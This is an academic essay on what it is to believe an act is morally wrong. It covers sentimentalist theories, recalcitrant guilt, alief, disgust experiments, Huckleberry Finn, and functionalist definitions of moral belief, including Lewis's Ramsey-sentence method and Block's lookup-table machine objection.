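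In *Sentimentalism naturalized*, Shaun Nichols argues that recent sentimentalist accounts are far too complex to describe everyday moral judgment. A four-year-old can say that hitting is wrong, but she probably has no view about when guilt makes sense. Nichols thinks that people learn rules, and that some have special authority because they forbid things that upset us anyway, such as making others suffer. On his view, someone can apply such a rule on a particular occasion without feeling anything.

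Antti Kauppinen thinks that emotions make up moral intuitions but not moral beliefs. In *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, Kauppinen (2013) uses "intuition" to mean a state in which something seems to be so, whether or not the person accepts it, just as an oar in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, a committed utilitarian may believe that a doctor ought to secretly kill one healthy person to save five patients, even though the act seems wrong to the utilitarian. Kauppinen argues that for an act to seem wrong is for it to feel wrong from a point of view that any reasonable person could share.

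On this account, the utilitarian's belief is a commitment he relies on in reasoning and planning. People can acquire moral beliefs by argument or from someone they trust, without feeling anything. Kauppinen therefore thinks that intuitions motivate by themselves but beliefs do not, which would make each side in the dispute about motivation partly right.

### Guilt at the theatre

Rawls describes a man who, like the woman in the earlier example, has rejected a religious ban on going to the theatre but still feels guilty there. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant if it persists even though the person judges it unwarranted. In *Response to Nancy Daukas*, Jones (2012) places such emotions on a continuum from phobias to everyday cases, such as anger that lingers after we realise it rested on a mistake, so recalcitrance is not always a sign of disorder.

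Rawls denies that the man has "proper guilt feelings", because he isn't about to apologise to anyone or resolve to stay away from plays. On Rawls's view, he feels only an unease that resembles guilt. Yet Rawls accepts neurotic guilt as real guilt, because he assumes that a deeper psychological investigation would reveal what it has in common with other guilt. The man's upbringing explains his feeling very well, so it is unclear why his should not count too. Still, it is useful to check, as Rawls does, whether the feeling comes with the other things guilty people typically want to do.

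For Prinz, the answer should depend on how much of the disposition survives. If the man feels guilty himself but has nothing against the rest of the audience, he has only part of it. But suppose he also feels flashes of anger at people queuing for tickets, and then reminds himself that they are doing nothing wrong. Prinz's account seems to imply that he still judges going to the theatre to be wrong, at least during the flashes. This is hard to accept, because the man rejects that judgment at the moment he supposedly makes it.

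Gibbard can say that the man doesn't accept the norm against going to the theatre but is still in its grip. He illustrates the difference with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many participants obeyed instructions to give someone what they thought were painful electric shocks. They accepted that hurting an innocent person was wrong, and would have said so in a discussion, but they were in the grip of norms of cooperation and politeness. In an abstract in Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), Jonathan Birch explains that Gibbard thinks only humans can accept a norm, and that doing so depends on language, whereas dogs can also be in the grip of one. Birch thinks that being in the grip of a norm includes many different things, from a bare tendency to act in some way to sophisticated unconscious guidance.

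On Kauppinen's account, we can also accept the man's claim that he doesn't believe going to the theatre is wrong. It merely seems wrong to him, much as a straight oar looks bent in water.

Gibbard would judge whether the man still believes in the ban by what he is prepared to avow in discussion, while Kauppinen would judge it by what he relies on when he reasons. Suppose he defends the theatre in every argument, but when his daughter asks which evening classes she may take, he rules out drama and looks for an excuse. The excuse makes it doubtful that only a feeling remains, because he appears to be using the old ban as a premise. Guilt that never affects his plans for himself or anyone else is much weaker evidence that he still believes in the ban.

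### Reluctance that involves no moral thought

The visitor who trembles on a glass walkway she believes is safe isn't breaking any rule, old or new. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) introduces the word "alief" for her state, an automatic association between how something appears, a feeling and an urge to act. On the walkway, it is roughly "high up, not safe, get off". Gendler thinks other animals have aliefs too.

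One of Gendler's examples comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin. After people had eaten a piece of good chocolate fudge, he and his colleagues offered them two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a muffin and the other like dog faeces. People were strikingly reluctant to eat the faeces-shaped piece, although they knew it contained the same ingredients.

Gendler considers several other explanations for such reactions:

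- The participants weren't trying to deceive the researchers.
- They weren't deceiving themselves either, since they readily agreed that the fudge was harmless.
- They weren't in any doubt. Someone who takes a small risk is relieved when nothing happens, but nobody who eats the fudge thinks they have had a lucky escape.
- Nor had they forgotten what it was, because people can hesitate while consciously thinking that the thing in front of them is harmless.

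The same checks are useful for moral reluctance. Imagine a man who can't bring himself to eat rabbit but says that it is no worse than eating chicken. If he says so without hesitation, has no doubts and doesn't think less of people who eat rabbit, his reluctance is probably like that of Rozin's participants. If he finds the question awkward and is relieved to learn that the stew is chicken because his conscience will be clear, he may have a moral belief that he doesn't like to admit.

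Not everyone accepts that there are aliefs. Albahari (2013) notes in *Alief or belief?* that some philosophers explain such reactions by belief instead, in which case the visitor must in some way believe that the walkway is dangerous. Kauppinen thinks that some supposed aliefs are beliefs and that the others are cases where something merely seems to be so. He also argues that aliefs can't serve as moral intuitions, because an intuition gives a person some reason to believe that an act is wrong and an alief doesn't. The man has some reason to believe that eating rabbit is wrong if it seems wrong to him, but he may have none if he only associates rabbits with his childhood pet.

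*Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) shows how strongly the body can react to an act that nobody thinks is harmful. Participants performed pretend violence that they knew was harmless, such as firing a fake gun in the experimenter's face. The researchers measured how much the participants' peripheral blood vessels narrowed, which they took as a sign of aversion. The vessels narrowed more in people who performed the pretend violence than in people who watched it or who performed nonviolent actions that took as much effort.

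The participants presumably didn't believe that it was wrong to fire a fake gun when a researcher asked them to. They seem to have been averse to the action itself, with its familiar look and movements, and not only to its consequences. Similarly, someone may be unable to wring a chicken's neck and yet buy chicken every week with a clear conscience. His reluctance doesn't show that he believes killing chickens is wrong.

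All three sentimentalist accounts can avoid this mistake. Prinz can say that flinching from an action isn't the same as being disposed to blame people for it. On Gibbard's account, the participants made no moral judgment against firing the fake gun unless they thought it would make sense to feel guilty about it. Kauppinen distinguishes intuitions from knee-jerk reactions that only resemble them.

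Aversion and moral judgment may still be connected. In another part of the research, Cushman and colleagues found that people whose blood vessels narrowed more under stress were less willing to endorse harming someone in a moral dilemma. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that aversion caused their answers. If aversion did cause them, it would help explain why these people held their moral view, but other people might have the same aversion without holding that view.

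### Whether disgust makes people more severe

To find out whether a feeling can cause a moral judgment, researchers have to produce the feeling and see whether the judgment changes. Many have done this with disgust, by exposing people to a foul smell, for example, and then asking them to judge unrelated acts.

In an influential experiment of this kind, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave 57 people a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water, and asked them how wrong various acts were. Those who had the bitter drink gave harsher ratings. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) combined 11 repetitions of the experiment, with 1,137 participants in total, and found little or no support for the original result. In one analysis, people who had the bitter drink were harsher than people who had water but not harsher than people who had the sweet drink, which would be odd if disgust were responsible.

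*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) had already cast doubt on the wider research. Landy and Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person from the disgusted group would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. After they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate was −0.01, effectively zero.

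These results count against the idea that people base their moral judgments on whatever they happen to be feeling, but they count less against Prinz's general view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, sentimentalists can argue that people condemn the same sorts of things that upset them anyway, without relying on feelings with an unrelated cause. Someone disgusted by a smell in the room isn't disgusted by the act she is judging, so Prinz need not expect the smell to make her condemn it.

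Studies have found that people who are more easily disgusted are more likely to say that abortion and gay marriage are wrong. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* warns against inferring from such differences between people that a passing feeling of disgust would make anyone more conservative. Upbringing or religion, for example, might affect both a person's moral views and how easily she is disgusted.

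Disgust at meat is an unreliable sign that someone believes eating it is wrong. A vegetarian who believes this may like the smell of bacon, while a butcher's apprentice who feels sick throughout his first week may have no moral doubts about the job. Disgust is more informative if it depends on morally relevant facts. Suppose a woman enjoys a sausage until she learns how the pig lived, and then can't finish it. The pig's treatment put her off, but we would still have to ask whether she thinks eating the sausage is wrong.

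### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, set before the American Civil War, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up among people who regard helping a runaway as stealing from the owner. He feels guilty about helping Jim and sets off to turn him in. As he leaves, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. When Huck meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't go through with it, and lies to protect Jim.

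Huck's guilt suggests that he thinks helping Jim is wrong, but his reluctance to turn Jim in suggests that he thinks betraying him is wrong. He says that helping Jim is wrong, but he doesn't turn him in.

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), Jonathan Bennett takes Huck to believe that he ought to turn Jim in. Huck has a bad morality, but sympathy for his friend stops him from acting on it. Bennett stresses that sympathy is a feeling, not a moral judgment. Huck can give reasons for turning Jim in but none against it, and he regards his failure to do it as weakness.

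Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), agrees that Huck doesn't believe he is doing right, but thinks Bennett gives him too little credit. While they travel together, Huck keeps noticing that Jim has hopes and fears like his own. Huck never concludes that Jim is a person who deserves the same treatment as anyone else, but he responds to him as one. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he acts for the reasons that make his act right, even though he doesn't recognise them as moral reasons.

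On Arpaly's reading, a person's reluctance can reflect a good understanding of what matters without being a moral belief. Jones similarly argues that recalcitrant emotions can correct poor judgment because they don't simply follow it. Huck would do better to trust his reluctance than his principles. That gives him a reason to change his mind, but it doesn't show that he already has.

Kauppinen thinks that Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in, although doing so doesn't seem right to him. If it merely appears to Huck that slaves deserve respect, he may treat them well, but he won't assume that they deserve it when he makes plans or draws conclusions. We can check this against the rest of the novel. Huck later writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, thinks about his friendship with Jim, and tears the letter up with the words "All right, then, I'll go to hell". He thinks he is choosing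 to do wrong, and he doesn't conclude that slavery is unjust or that he should help other slaves escape.

Prinz's account makes Huck's state of mind harder to describe. Huck is disposed to feel guilty if he helps Jim, and he says he would feel just as bad if he gave him up. If both feelings are guilt, and Huck would also blame others for each act, he seems to judge both acts wrong. That is possible, since people can feel that they will do wrong whatever they choose. But this description leaves out that Huck accepts only one of these judgments, which both Gibbard and Kauppinen can explain.

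### When observers like the feeling better than the belief

People's own values affect which part of another person they consider genuine. This is one reason for modern readers to be wary of saying that Huck really knew all along that slavery was wrong.

In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. What people considered good depended on their own values, so liberals and conservatives came to different conclusions about the same person's true self.

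A further study compared beliefs with feelings. In one version of its story, Mark is a Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. In another, he believes that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. Participants' answers about Mark's true self depended on which side of him they agreed with, whether that was his belief or his feeling. If they had simply regarded feelings as deeper than beliefs, they would all have identified his true self with his attraction in the first version and his discomfort in the second.

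The participants judged what belonged to Mark's true self, not what he believed, and someone could think that a belief he sincerely holds is not part of who he really is. The results still give reason for caution about using feelings to overrule what a person says. Reversing Huck's case tests the view that his reluctance reveals his real moral belief. In the reversed case, a boy sincerely says that slavery is wrong and sets out to help a runaway, but feels so uneasy about breaking the law that he turns back. A reader who wouldn't say that this boy really believes in slavery needs a better reason than Huck's reluctance for saying that Huck really opposes it.

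## Can a moral belief be defined by what it does?

What a person says, does and feels can each mislead others about whether she thinks an act is wrong. Functionalists try to define the belief by how all of these are normally related. In *What Is Functionalism?*, Block (2007) illustrates this kind of definition with a carburettor, which is whatever mixes petrol with air and sends the mixture to the ignition chamber. Its shape and material don't matter as long as it does this job. Similarly, the belief that eating meat is wrong would be whatever state does a certain job in a person's life, but it is hard to say what that job is.

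### The job of a moral belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers endorse functionalism about belief without sketching the causal role they have in mind. Those who do sketch it tend to list four causal links. Beliefs typically cause people to believe what plainly follows from them. Looking at something in good light typically causes accurate beliefs about it. Someone who wants something and believes an act would bring it about typically intends to do the act, unless she has a stronger contrary desire. And people typically assert what they believe when conditions favour sincerity.

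Moral beliefs enter into reasoning and sincere speech much as other beliefs do, but their link with perception is less straightforward. Two people who see a man kick a dog can agree that he kicked it and that it yelped, while only one of them comes to believe that he did wrong. The four links also leave out guilt and blame, so a definition of moral belief needs its own list of links.

A moral belief typically comes from things such as arguments, the word of people one trusts, or the sight of someone being hurt or betrayed. A woman might come to believe that eating meat is wrong because she reads Singer, because her sister tells her so, or because she sees a farmer send a hand-reared lamb to slaughter. The belief leads her to similar conclusions about similar cases, such as wearing fur. It makes her prone to guilt if she eats meat and to resentment when others do. She also tends to refuse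 meat, to say that eating it is wrong, and to blame people who eat it. These are only tendencies, so hunger or politeness can sometimes stop any of them from showing.

### Turning the list into a definition

The list mentions guilt, so a definition based on it seems open to Alston's charge of circularity. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, the philosopher David Lewis (1972) avoids this kind of circularity with a method that builds on Frank Ramsey's work.

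Lewis imagines a detective at a country house who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has heard of X, Y or Z before, but the detective has described what each of them did. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. This works even though the detective described X partly by his dealings with Z, and Z partly by his dealings with X.

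Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind. We collect platitudes about mental states, meaning things that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows, and join them into one long statement, the theory T. A miniature T for moral belief might say:

Seeing an act hurt someone, or hearing people condemn it, tends to make a person judge it wrong. That judgment tends to make them avoid the act, say "that's wrong", feel guilty if they do it, and feel resentment if others do it. Guilt then tends to make people apologise, and resentment tends to make them complain.

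Next, we replace the name of each mental state with a variable, using x₁ for "judging wrong", x₂ for "guilt" and x₃ for "resentment". This gives the claim that there are three states such that seeing an act hurt someone tends to cause x₁ towards that act, x₁ tends to cause x₂ in people who do the act, x₂ tends to cause apologies, and so on. Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence of the theory. A stricter version would also replace "seeing" and "condemn", since only something with a mind can see or condemn.

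Adapting Block's formula for pain, we can now define the belief:

> S believes that A is wrong if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∃x₃ [T(x₁, x₂, x₃) & S has x₁ towards A]

- S is a person, and A is a kind of act, such as eating meat.
- ∃ means "there is", so the opening symbols mean "there are states x₁, x₂ and x₃".
- T(x₁, x₂, x₃) is the whole theory with the variables in place. It is true of three states if they have the causes and effects that T describes.
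- & means "and".
- "S has x₁ towards A" means that S is in the state that does the job of judging wrong, and that the state is about A.

The last part lets one definition cover every kind of act. Lewis similarly treats belief in general as a single relation between people and propositions, much as centigrade temperature relates objects to numbers, so we don't have to define a separate state for each thing a person might believe.

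The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) suggests thinking of a Ramsey sentence as defining mental states "all at once". Guilt and moral judgment each help to identify the other, but both also have causes and effects outside the mind. This answers Alston's charge of circularity, provided the theory T contains enough detail.

The miniature T doesn't single out moral judgment, guilt and resentment. A man who can't stand slurping, which his mother always condemned, might avoid it, feel embarrassed when he slurps and get irritated when others do. His embarrassment would make him apologise, and his irritation would make him complain. His dislike, embarrassment and irritation could therefore fit T about as well as moral judgment, guilt and resentment do. Lewis thinks that if two different trios fitted the detective's story equally well, "X", "Y" and "Z" would name nobody.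 A usable T would need more platitudes, for example that guilty people want to make amends even when nobody has noticed what they did.

### What this adds to behaviourism

Lewis's method avoids Chisholm's objection to behaviourism because it treats the believer's other beliefs and desires as variables too. A fuller T might include the claim that people who judge an act wrong avoid it if they recognise it and want nothing else more. T would then define recognising, wanting and judging wrong together.

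Block describes two further differences between behaviourism and functionalism. Behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle didn't regard mental states as causes. For Ryle, to call a glass brittle is only to say that it breaks easily, and to say that a woman thinks eating meat is wrong would only be to say what she would do in various circumstances. Functionalists hold that her belief is a real state and that it causes her to do things like push away a plate of meat.

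Functionalists also consider how mental states affect one another, which matters when people pretend. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who are in pain but are disposed to behave exactly as if they weren't. We can also imagine a spy in a vegetarian commune, so well trained that he would refuse and condemn meat in any situation. A behaviourist has to say that he thinks eating meat is wrong, but a functionalist can deny it, because loyalty to his employers explains his refusals and he would feel no guilt about eating a steak.

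### The whole role or most of it

If Lewis's detective made a small mistake, such as saying that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, we would still conclude that Y is Peacock. For the same reason, Lewis doesn't require every platitude about the mind to be true. His preferred T is "a disjunction of all conjunctions of most of them", so it is true as long as most of the platitudes are.

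This allows for mistakes about people in general, but it leaves open whether a particular person who lacks part of the usual pattern has the belief. A strict definition would require her to have the whole pattern, and a looser one would require only most of it. We can test both definitions on the three disputed cases if we add some detail to each.

| Part of the role | Calls eating meat wrong, eats it without a qualm | Calls it innocent, never eats it, felt guilty the one time she did | Gave up a childhood ban, eats it and feels guilty |
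|---|---|---|---|
| Has a typical cause | Yes, an argument | Yes, a visit to a slaughterhouse | Yes, her parents' teaching |
| Extends to similar cases | Yes, she calls fur wrong too | Yes, she won't wear fur either | No |
| Guilt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resentment of others | No | No | No |
| Avoiding the act | No | Yes | No |
| Saying it is wrong | Yes | No | No |
| Blaming others | Yes, in words | No | No |
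| **Believes it, if the whole role is necessary?** | No | No | No |
| **Believes it, if most of the role is enough?** | Yes (4 of 7) | Yes (4 of 7) | No (2 of 7) |

On the strict definition, none of the three believes that eating meat is wrong. But the definition would also exclude the calm vegetarian if she turned out to feel no guilt after eating meat, even though she seemed a fairly easy case of someone who believes it is wrong.

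A defender of the strict definition could reply that the tendency exists but something is masking it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar dispute about religious and political beliefs that resist evidence. Some philosophers classify these as a different kind of state from ordinary belief. Others think they would respond to evidence if something else, such as a need to protect one's self-image, didn't prevent it. Depression might similarly mask the guilt of the unmoved person in the first column, in which case her guilt should return when the depression lifts. If she has never been depressed and nothing else explains her calm, we have little reason to think she has a hidden tendency to feel guilty.

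The looser definition depends on how we count the parts. The unmoved person has four of the seven parts in the table, but she would have one of three if we counted only words, deeds and feelings. We could also raise her total by counting what she says in public separately from what she says to herself.

Some platitudes may also matter more than others. Lewis allows that one might be so important that no state could come close to playing the role without satisfying it. His example is the claim that nobody believes they are in pain unless they are, which he neither accepts nor rejects. A simple internalist would give this status to the claim that moral judgments motivate, while an externalist would treat it as one platitude among many. Both can write their view as a Ramsey sentence, which makes their disagreement precise but doesn't settle it.

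### Why these features go together

Björnsson and McPherson think merely counting features is superficial, because it doesn't explain why those features matter or what unites them. They suggest that the five features of a typical judgment of wrongness, from aversion to hostility, go together because they help people cooperate.

People who depend on one another need to deter anyone who would cheat or hurt them. Hostility deters because it can turn violent, which also makes it risky to show. The risk is smaller if others join in. This would explain why people are often hostile to those who see nothing wrong with an act, as well as to those who do it. Someone who shows guilt signals that he is already inclined to stop, which calms others down, and that he is a more reliable partner. These features thus tend to reinforce one another.

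The same purpose would explain why we accept imperfect examples of moral judgment. David Merli imagines a society that uses "wrong" much as we do, but whose members typically respond to wrongdoing with contempt and shame instead of resentment and guilt. They still seem to make moral judgments. A definition that requires guilt would exclude them, while one that requires only disapproval would include a sports fan booing her own team. Björnsson and McPherson think we count people as making moral judgments when their attitudes are close enough to ours for moral argument to have some chance of producing agreement. We hesitate to count Philippa Foot's imaginary man, who holds that clasping one's hands three times a day is good in itself, because ordinary moral arguments would have no effect on him.

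Björnsson and McPherson also compare moral judgments to hearts. A badly clogged heart is still a heart, and so is one that hasn't finished developing. Likewise, a person may still make moral judgments after a breakdown has stopped them from motivating her, and a child may make them before he cares about them. Someone who has never cared but takes part in moral argument is more like an artificial heart, which we may be less sure how to classify. On this account, it matters whether the unmoved person used to feel guilty about eating meat, and not only what tendencies she has now.

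The lapsed believer and the woman who says eating meat is innocent both feel guilt but don't accept that they have done wrong. Björnsson and McPherson think we may be tempted to say either that such people only feel as if the act were wrong, or that deep down they believe it is wrong. Their account explains why we hesitate between these descriptions, but not which one is true.

This account does help to separate moral judgment from taste. A woman who thinks an actor ruined a play may wish that he had stayed at home, and may argue with anyone who liked him. But she bases her judgment on how the performance looked and sounded, and it leads her to skip his next play, not to shun him in the street. A taboo is a moral matter on this account if people think that breaking it does harm. A villager who objects to one family's visit to the theatre has the right kind of grounds if he expects God to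 punish everyone for it, but not if he merely shudders at the idea.

Etiquette is harder to classify. Björnsson and McPherson describe "quasi-moral" judgments that support cooperation within a family, a gang or a group of fans, and judgments about table manners might be among them. A man who uses the wrong fork might not be invited back, but only hosts who care about table manners would exclude him for it.

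They admit that their account rests on guesses about psychology that need testing. It also mainly describes when people attribute moral judgments, and it may be useful to attribute one to someone who hasn't made it. For example, parents tell a toddler who has snatched a toy that he knows it was wrong, partly because they hope he will come to think so.

### Defining "wrong" itself

Björnsson and McPherson use their account to defend non-cognitivism, since they think a practical purpose unites moral judgments, not a shared description of the world. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) apply Lewis's method of functional definition to moral words and conclude instead that these words describe real features of acts.

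Their T is folk morality, the moral theory implicit in ordinary thinking. It contains claims about which acts are wrong, such as that killing typically is. It connects moral claims with one another, for example by implying that the best option is always permissible. It also connects moral beliefs with conduct: people who believe that they ought to give up meat tend to become vegetarians. Jackson and Pettit call these input, internal role and output clauses. For an act to be wrong is for it to have the property that fills the place of "wrong" in the theory:

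> A is wrong if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [T(x₁, …, xₙ) & A has x₁]

Here the variables stand for properties such as wrongness, goodness and fairness, with x₁ standing for wrongness. The formula therefore specifies what someone believes about eating meat when she believes it is wrong, but not what puts her in that state.

*Moral Functionalism And Moral Motivation* (van Roojen, 1995) reviews an earlier paper in which Jackson and Pettit proposed that a person can hold a moral belief in two ways. She can grasp the concepts involved and explicitly assent to the claim, or she can be disposed to think and choose accordingly, for instance by treating similar cases alike and preferring options she regards as right. Ideally she would do both, but either is enough.

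On this view, the unmoved person believes intellectually that eating meat is wrong, and the woman who calls meat innocent may believe it through her dispositions. The lapsed believer's guilt alone seems insufficient for either kind of belief. The view describes all three people quite well, but it implies that the woman would hold two contradictory beliefs, because she also assents to the claim that eating meat is *not* wrong. There would then be no simple answer to the question of which one she really holds.

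Jackson and Pettit support their view with the debate over utilitarianism, which says roughly that we ought always to bring about the most happiness. Critics object that it would sometimes permit punishing the innocent, that it makes even the most demanding act compulsory if it is best, and that nobody could live up to it. The first objection concerns input clauses, the second internal role clauses, and the third output clauses. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could answer all three, the debate would be over, as we would expect if the clauses give moral words their meaning.

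But people disagree about the clauses. If a vegetarian and a butcher have different theories of what is wrong, they may mean different things by "wrong", and then the butcher wouldn't be contradicting the vegetarian when he says that eating meat isn't wrong. Jackson and Pettit hope that reflection will lead people towards a shared "mature" folk morality. If it doesn't, they accept that some moral disagreements will be merely verbal. The vegetarian and the butcher probably agree on enough, such as that cruelty is wrong and that wrongdoing needs an excuse, to have a real disagreement about meat.

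Van Roojen asks whether only one property fills each role in the theory. If words like "reason" and "rational" count as moral terms, they become variables too, and more combinations of properties may fit. If they don't, it is less clear that the theory has explained morality in purely natural terms. In their later work, Jackson and Pettit accept properties that come close enough to filling the roles, pointing out that physicists kept the word "atom" after discovering that atoms can be split.

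The three sorts of clause don't separate morality from etiquette, because etiquette has them too. In etiquette, certain acts count as rude, rudeness calls for an apology, and people tend to avoid what they think is rude. Any difference must come from the content of the clauses. Jackson and Pettit think that moral thinking arose from the need to balance competing interests within a community, a need that hermits don't have. This helps distinguish morality from taste, since a hermit can dislike liver. It helps less with etiquette, which also makes it easier to live with others. A family with a taboo against theatre-going could hold a real moral belief about it if they reason about it as they do about other wrongs, though a mature morality would presumably reject that belief.

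### From moral words to moral thoughts

Inferentialists explain what moral sentences mean by the inferences they license. Suppose someone reasons from "repeating this gossip would gratuitously harm someone" to "I shall not repeat it". On one inferentialist view, when she says that it is wrong to inflict gratuitous harm, she makes explicit her commitment to such inferences. Brown (2025), in *Moral inferentialism and moral psychology*, argues that inferentialists haven't adequately explained what it is to *think* that an act is wrong, although their approach looks like a promising basis for a functional definition of moral belief.

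Their rules concern public commitments, not states of mind. In a version by Warren that Brown quotes, someone who says that people ought to do something may be committed to feeling guilty if she fails to do it, and to disapproving of others who fail, whatever she wants. Such claims differ from expressions of taste because they don't depend on desire. A man who avoids liver only because he hates it can start eating it once he likes it. Rules of etiquette also apply to people who don't care about them, though they seldom call for guilt or punishment. But a person can be committed to feeling guilty without having any disposition to feel it. The unmoved person takes on this commitment when she calls eating meat wrong, and we still don't know whether she believes what she says.

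Inferentialists could say that to believe an act is wrong is to be disposed to sincerely assert that it is wrong. Brown replies that this disposition isn't sufficient, since people can be sincere and still wrong about what they believe. It isn't necessary either, because people can discover, perhaps with a therapist, a belief they weren't previously ready to state. Inferentialists also can't borrow a general theory of belief, such as one that identifies beliefs with stored representations, because such theories explain beliefs by how they represent the world, and inferentialists deny that moral beliefs represent the world.

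Brown concludes that moral beliefs must play a "directive role", meaning that they govern what people do and feel. This is broader than simple internalism. Someone who believes that a stranger did wrong may have nothing to do about it, but the belief can explain her anger. A conditional belief can also play this role. For example, someone may believe that if killing animals for food is wrong, then so is supporting industries that rely on it. This belief may help to explain why she gives up dairy products once she decides that the killing is wrong.

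Brown points out that expressivists already explain moral belief in much this way, so inferentialists lose one of their supposed advantages over them. He leaves it to others to describe the directive role precisely, and how we classify the hard cases depends on those details. The unmoved person's judgment directs what she says about fur, but not her diet or her feelings, and we can't tell from Brown's account whether that is enough. The belief that it is rude to arrive late also directs what people do and how embarrassed they feel. To distinguish it from a moral belief, we would have to add something about its grounds, or about the guilt and resentment that moral beliefs tend to cause.

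## What does a functional definition leave out?

Under a functional definition, the belief that an act is wrong is whatever state has the right causes, effects and links to other states. If that is correct, nothing could have the belief without such a state, or vice versa. Critics have described apparent exceptions of both kinds. Their objections concern the believer's internal workings, what she feels, what her belief is about, and the standards it ought to meet.

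### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that could hold an hour's conversation on any subject without thinking. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Block imagines a team of programmers listing every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

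If Aunt Bertha is a vegetarian, the machine will condemn eating meat, answer every objection and condemn wearing fur as well. Yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He argues that the same method could in principle control a robot, as long as its senses could register only a finite number of different scenes. Such a robot would push away bacon and look miserable if it had eaten some by mistake. For moral belief, the argument runs:

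1. The robot would behave in every situation just as someone who believes that eating meat is wrong might behave.
2. The robot has no beliefs.
3. So being able to behave like this isn't enough for believing that eating meat is wrong.

Nobody could build the machine in practice. On a rough estimate that Block considers, an hour's conversation consists of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ possibilities, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that behaviourists were making a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. He also denies that he is prejudiced against unfamiliar minds, since Martians might think very differently from us and still be intelligent. He rules out only processes as crude as looking up a stored reply.

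The argument succeeds against behaviourism, but a functionalist can accept it, because the machine has no state that plays the role of the belief that eating meat is wrong. It produces a sentence condemning fur because a programmer put that sentence at that point in the list, and this has nothing to do with why it produces one condemning meat.

A critic might still try to find the missing states. She could take every point in the list at which the programmers imagined Aunt Bertha feeling guilty, and define "guilt" as being at any of those points. Apologies would tend to follow, as they do with guilt. To exclude this, functionalists have to require that a mental state be a reasonably unified cause rather than a collection of unrelated causes with similar effects. This requirement is sensible, but it goes beyond the platitudes about guilt and judgment.

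Block thinks his table machine also undermines one defence of functionalism. He had earlier imagined a body run by a crowd of tiny people who together reproduce all the causal relations among a person's mental states. Functionalists often reply that they would still consider a friend intelligent if he turned out to have such a crowd inside him, since internal differences that don't affect behaviour are irrelevant. The table machine shows that some of these differences are relevant. But functionalists have a better reason to call the friend intelligent, because the crowd reproduces the right internal causes and the table doesn't. Block himself allows that some beings run by tiny people would be intelligent, though it is harder to believe that such a body would feel anything.

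### The role without the feeling

Suppose the body run by the crowd has a state that makes it apologise after eating meat, avoid meat afterwards and try to make amends, but that it never feels guilty or convinced of anything. This suggests a different objection:

1. A being could have states with all the causes and effects of moral judgment and guilt without feeling anything.
2. A being that can't feel anything doesn't believe that eating meat is wrong.
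3. So having states with those causes and effects isn't enough for the belief.

In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, Smithies defends a theory that would support the second premise. He holds that to believe something is to feel convinced of it, or to be disposed to feel convinced. On this theory, a sleeping vegetarian who feels nothing can still believe that eating meat is wrong, because she still has the disposition. During the 2020 American presidential election, Smithies was doubtful that Biden would win, then increasingly confident, and finally convinced. He thinks each of these states feels different, and that none of the feelings is just a bodily sensation or a voice in the head.

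Feeling convinced that eating meat is wrong differs from feeling guilty about eating it. On Smithies's theory, the woman who sincerely calls eating meat wrong but eats it without guilt believes that it's wrong, as long as she feels convinced. The lapsed believer feels guilty but isn't convinced, so she doesn't believe it's wrong. The woman who says eating meat isn't wrong but never eats it doesn't believe it's wrong either, unless something like repression or self-deception is hiding her conviction from her.

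Smithies also argues that a person could have a belief that plays none of the usual roles. His example is Karl, who feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse. Karl has almost no evidence for this, and his conviction doesn't make him anxious or lead him to call the police. Smithies argues that Karl is irrational both for being convinced without good evidence and for not acting on his conviction. He says that only beliefs have to meet these standards, so Karl's conviction must be a belief.

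Lewis's functionalist answer to such cases would be that Karl has the belief if he is in the kind of physical state that normally plays the role of that belief in human beings. Smithies replies that we can imagine a lone Martian whose convictions have as little effect as Karl's, and who belongs to no population in which such states play their normal role. Lewis has to deny that this Martian has beliefs. He admitted that it is counterintuitive for someone's state of mind to depend on what happens in other people, but saw no better option.

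Schwitzgebel would reject a different step. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he distinguishes belief, which is a disposition, from conscious judgment. He can therefore say that Karl makes an irrational judgment but doesn't fully believe it. Smithies considers this distinction spurious because he thinks the same standards apply to both. They seem to agree about what Karl feels and does but disagree about which part of it matters enough to call "belief".

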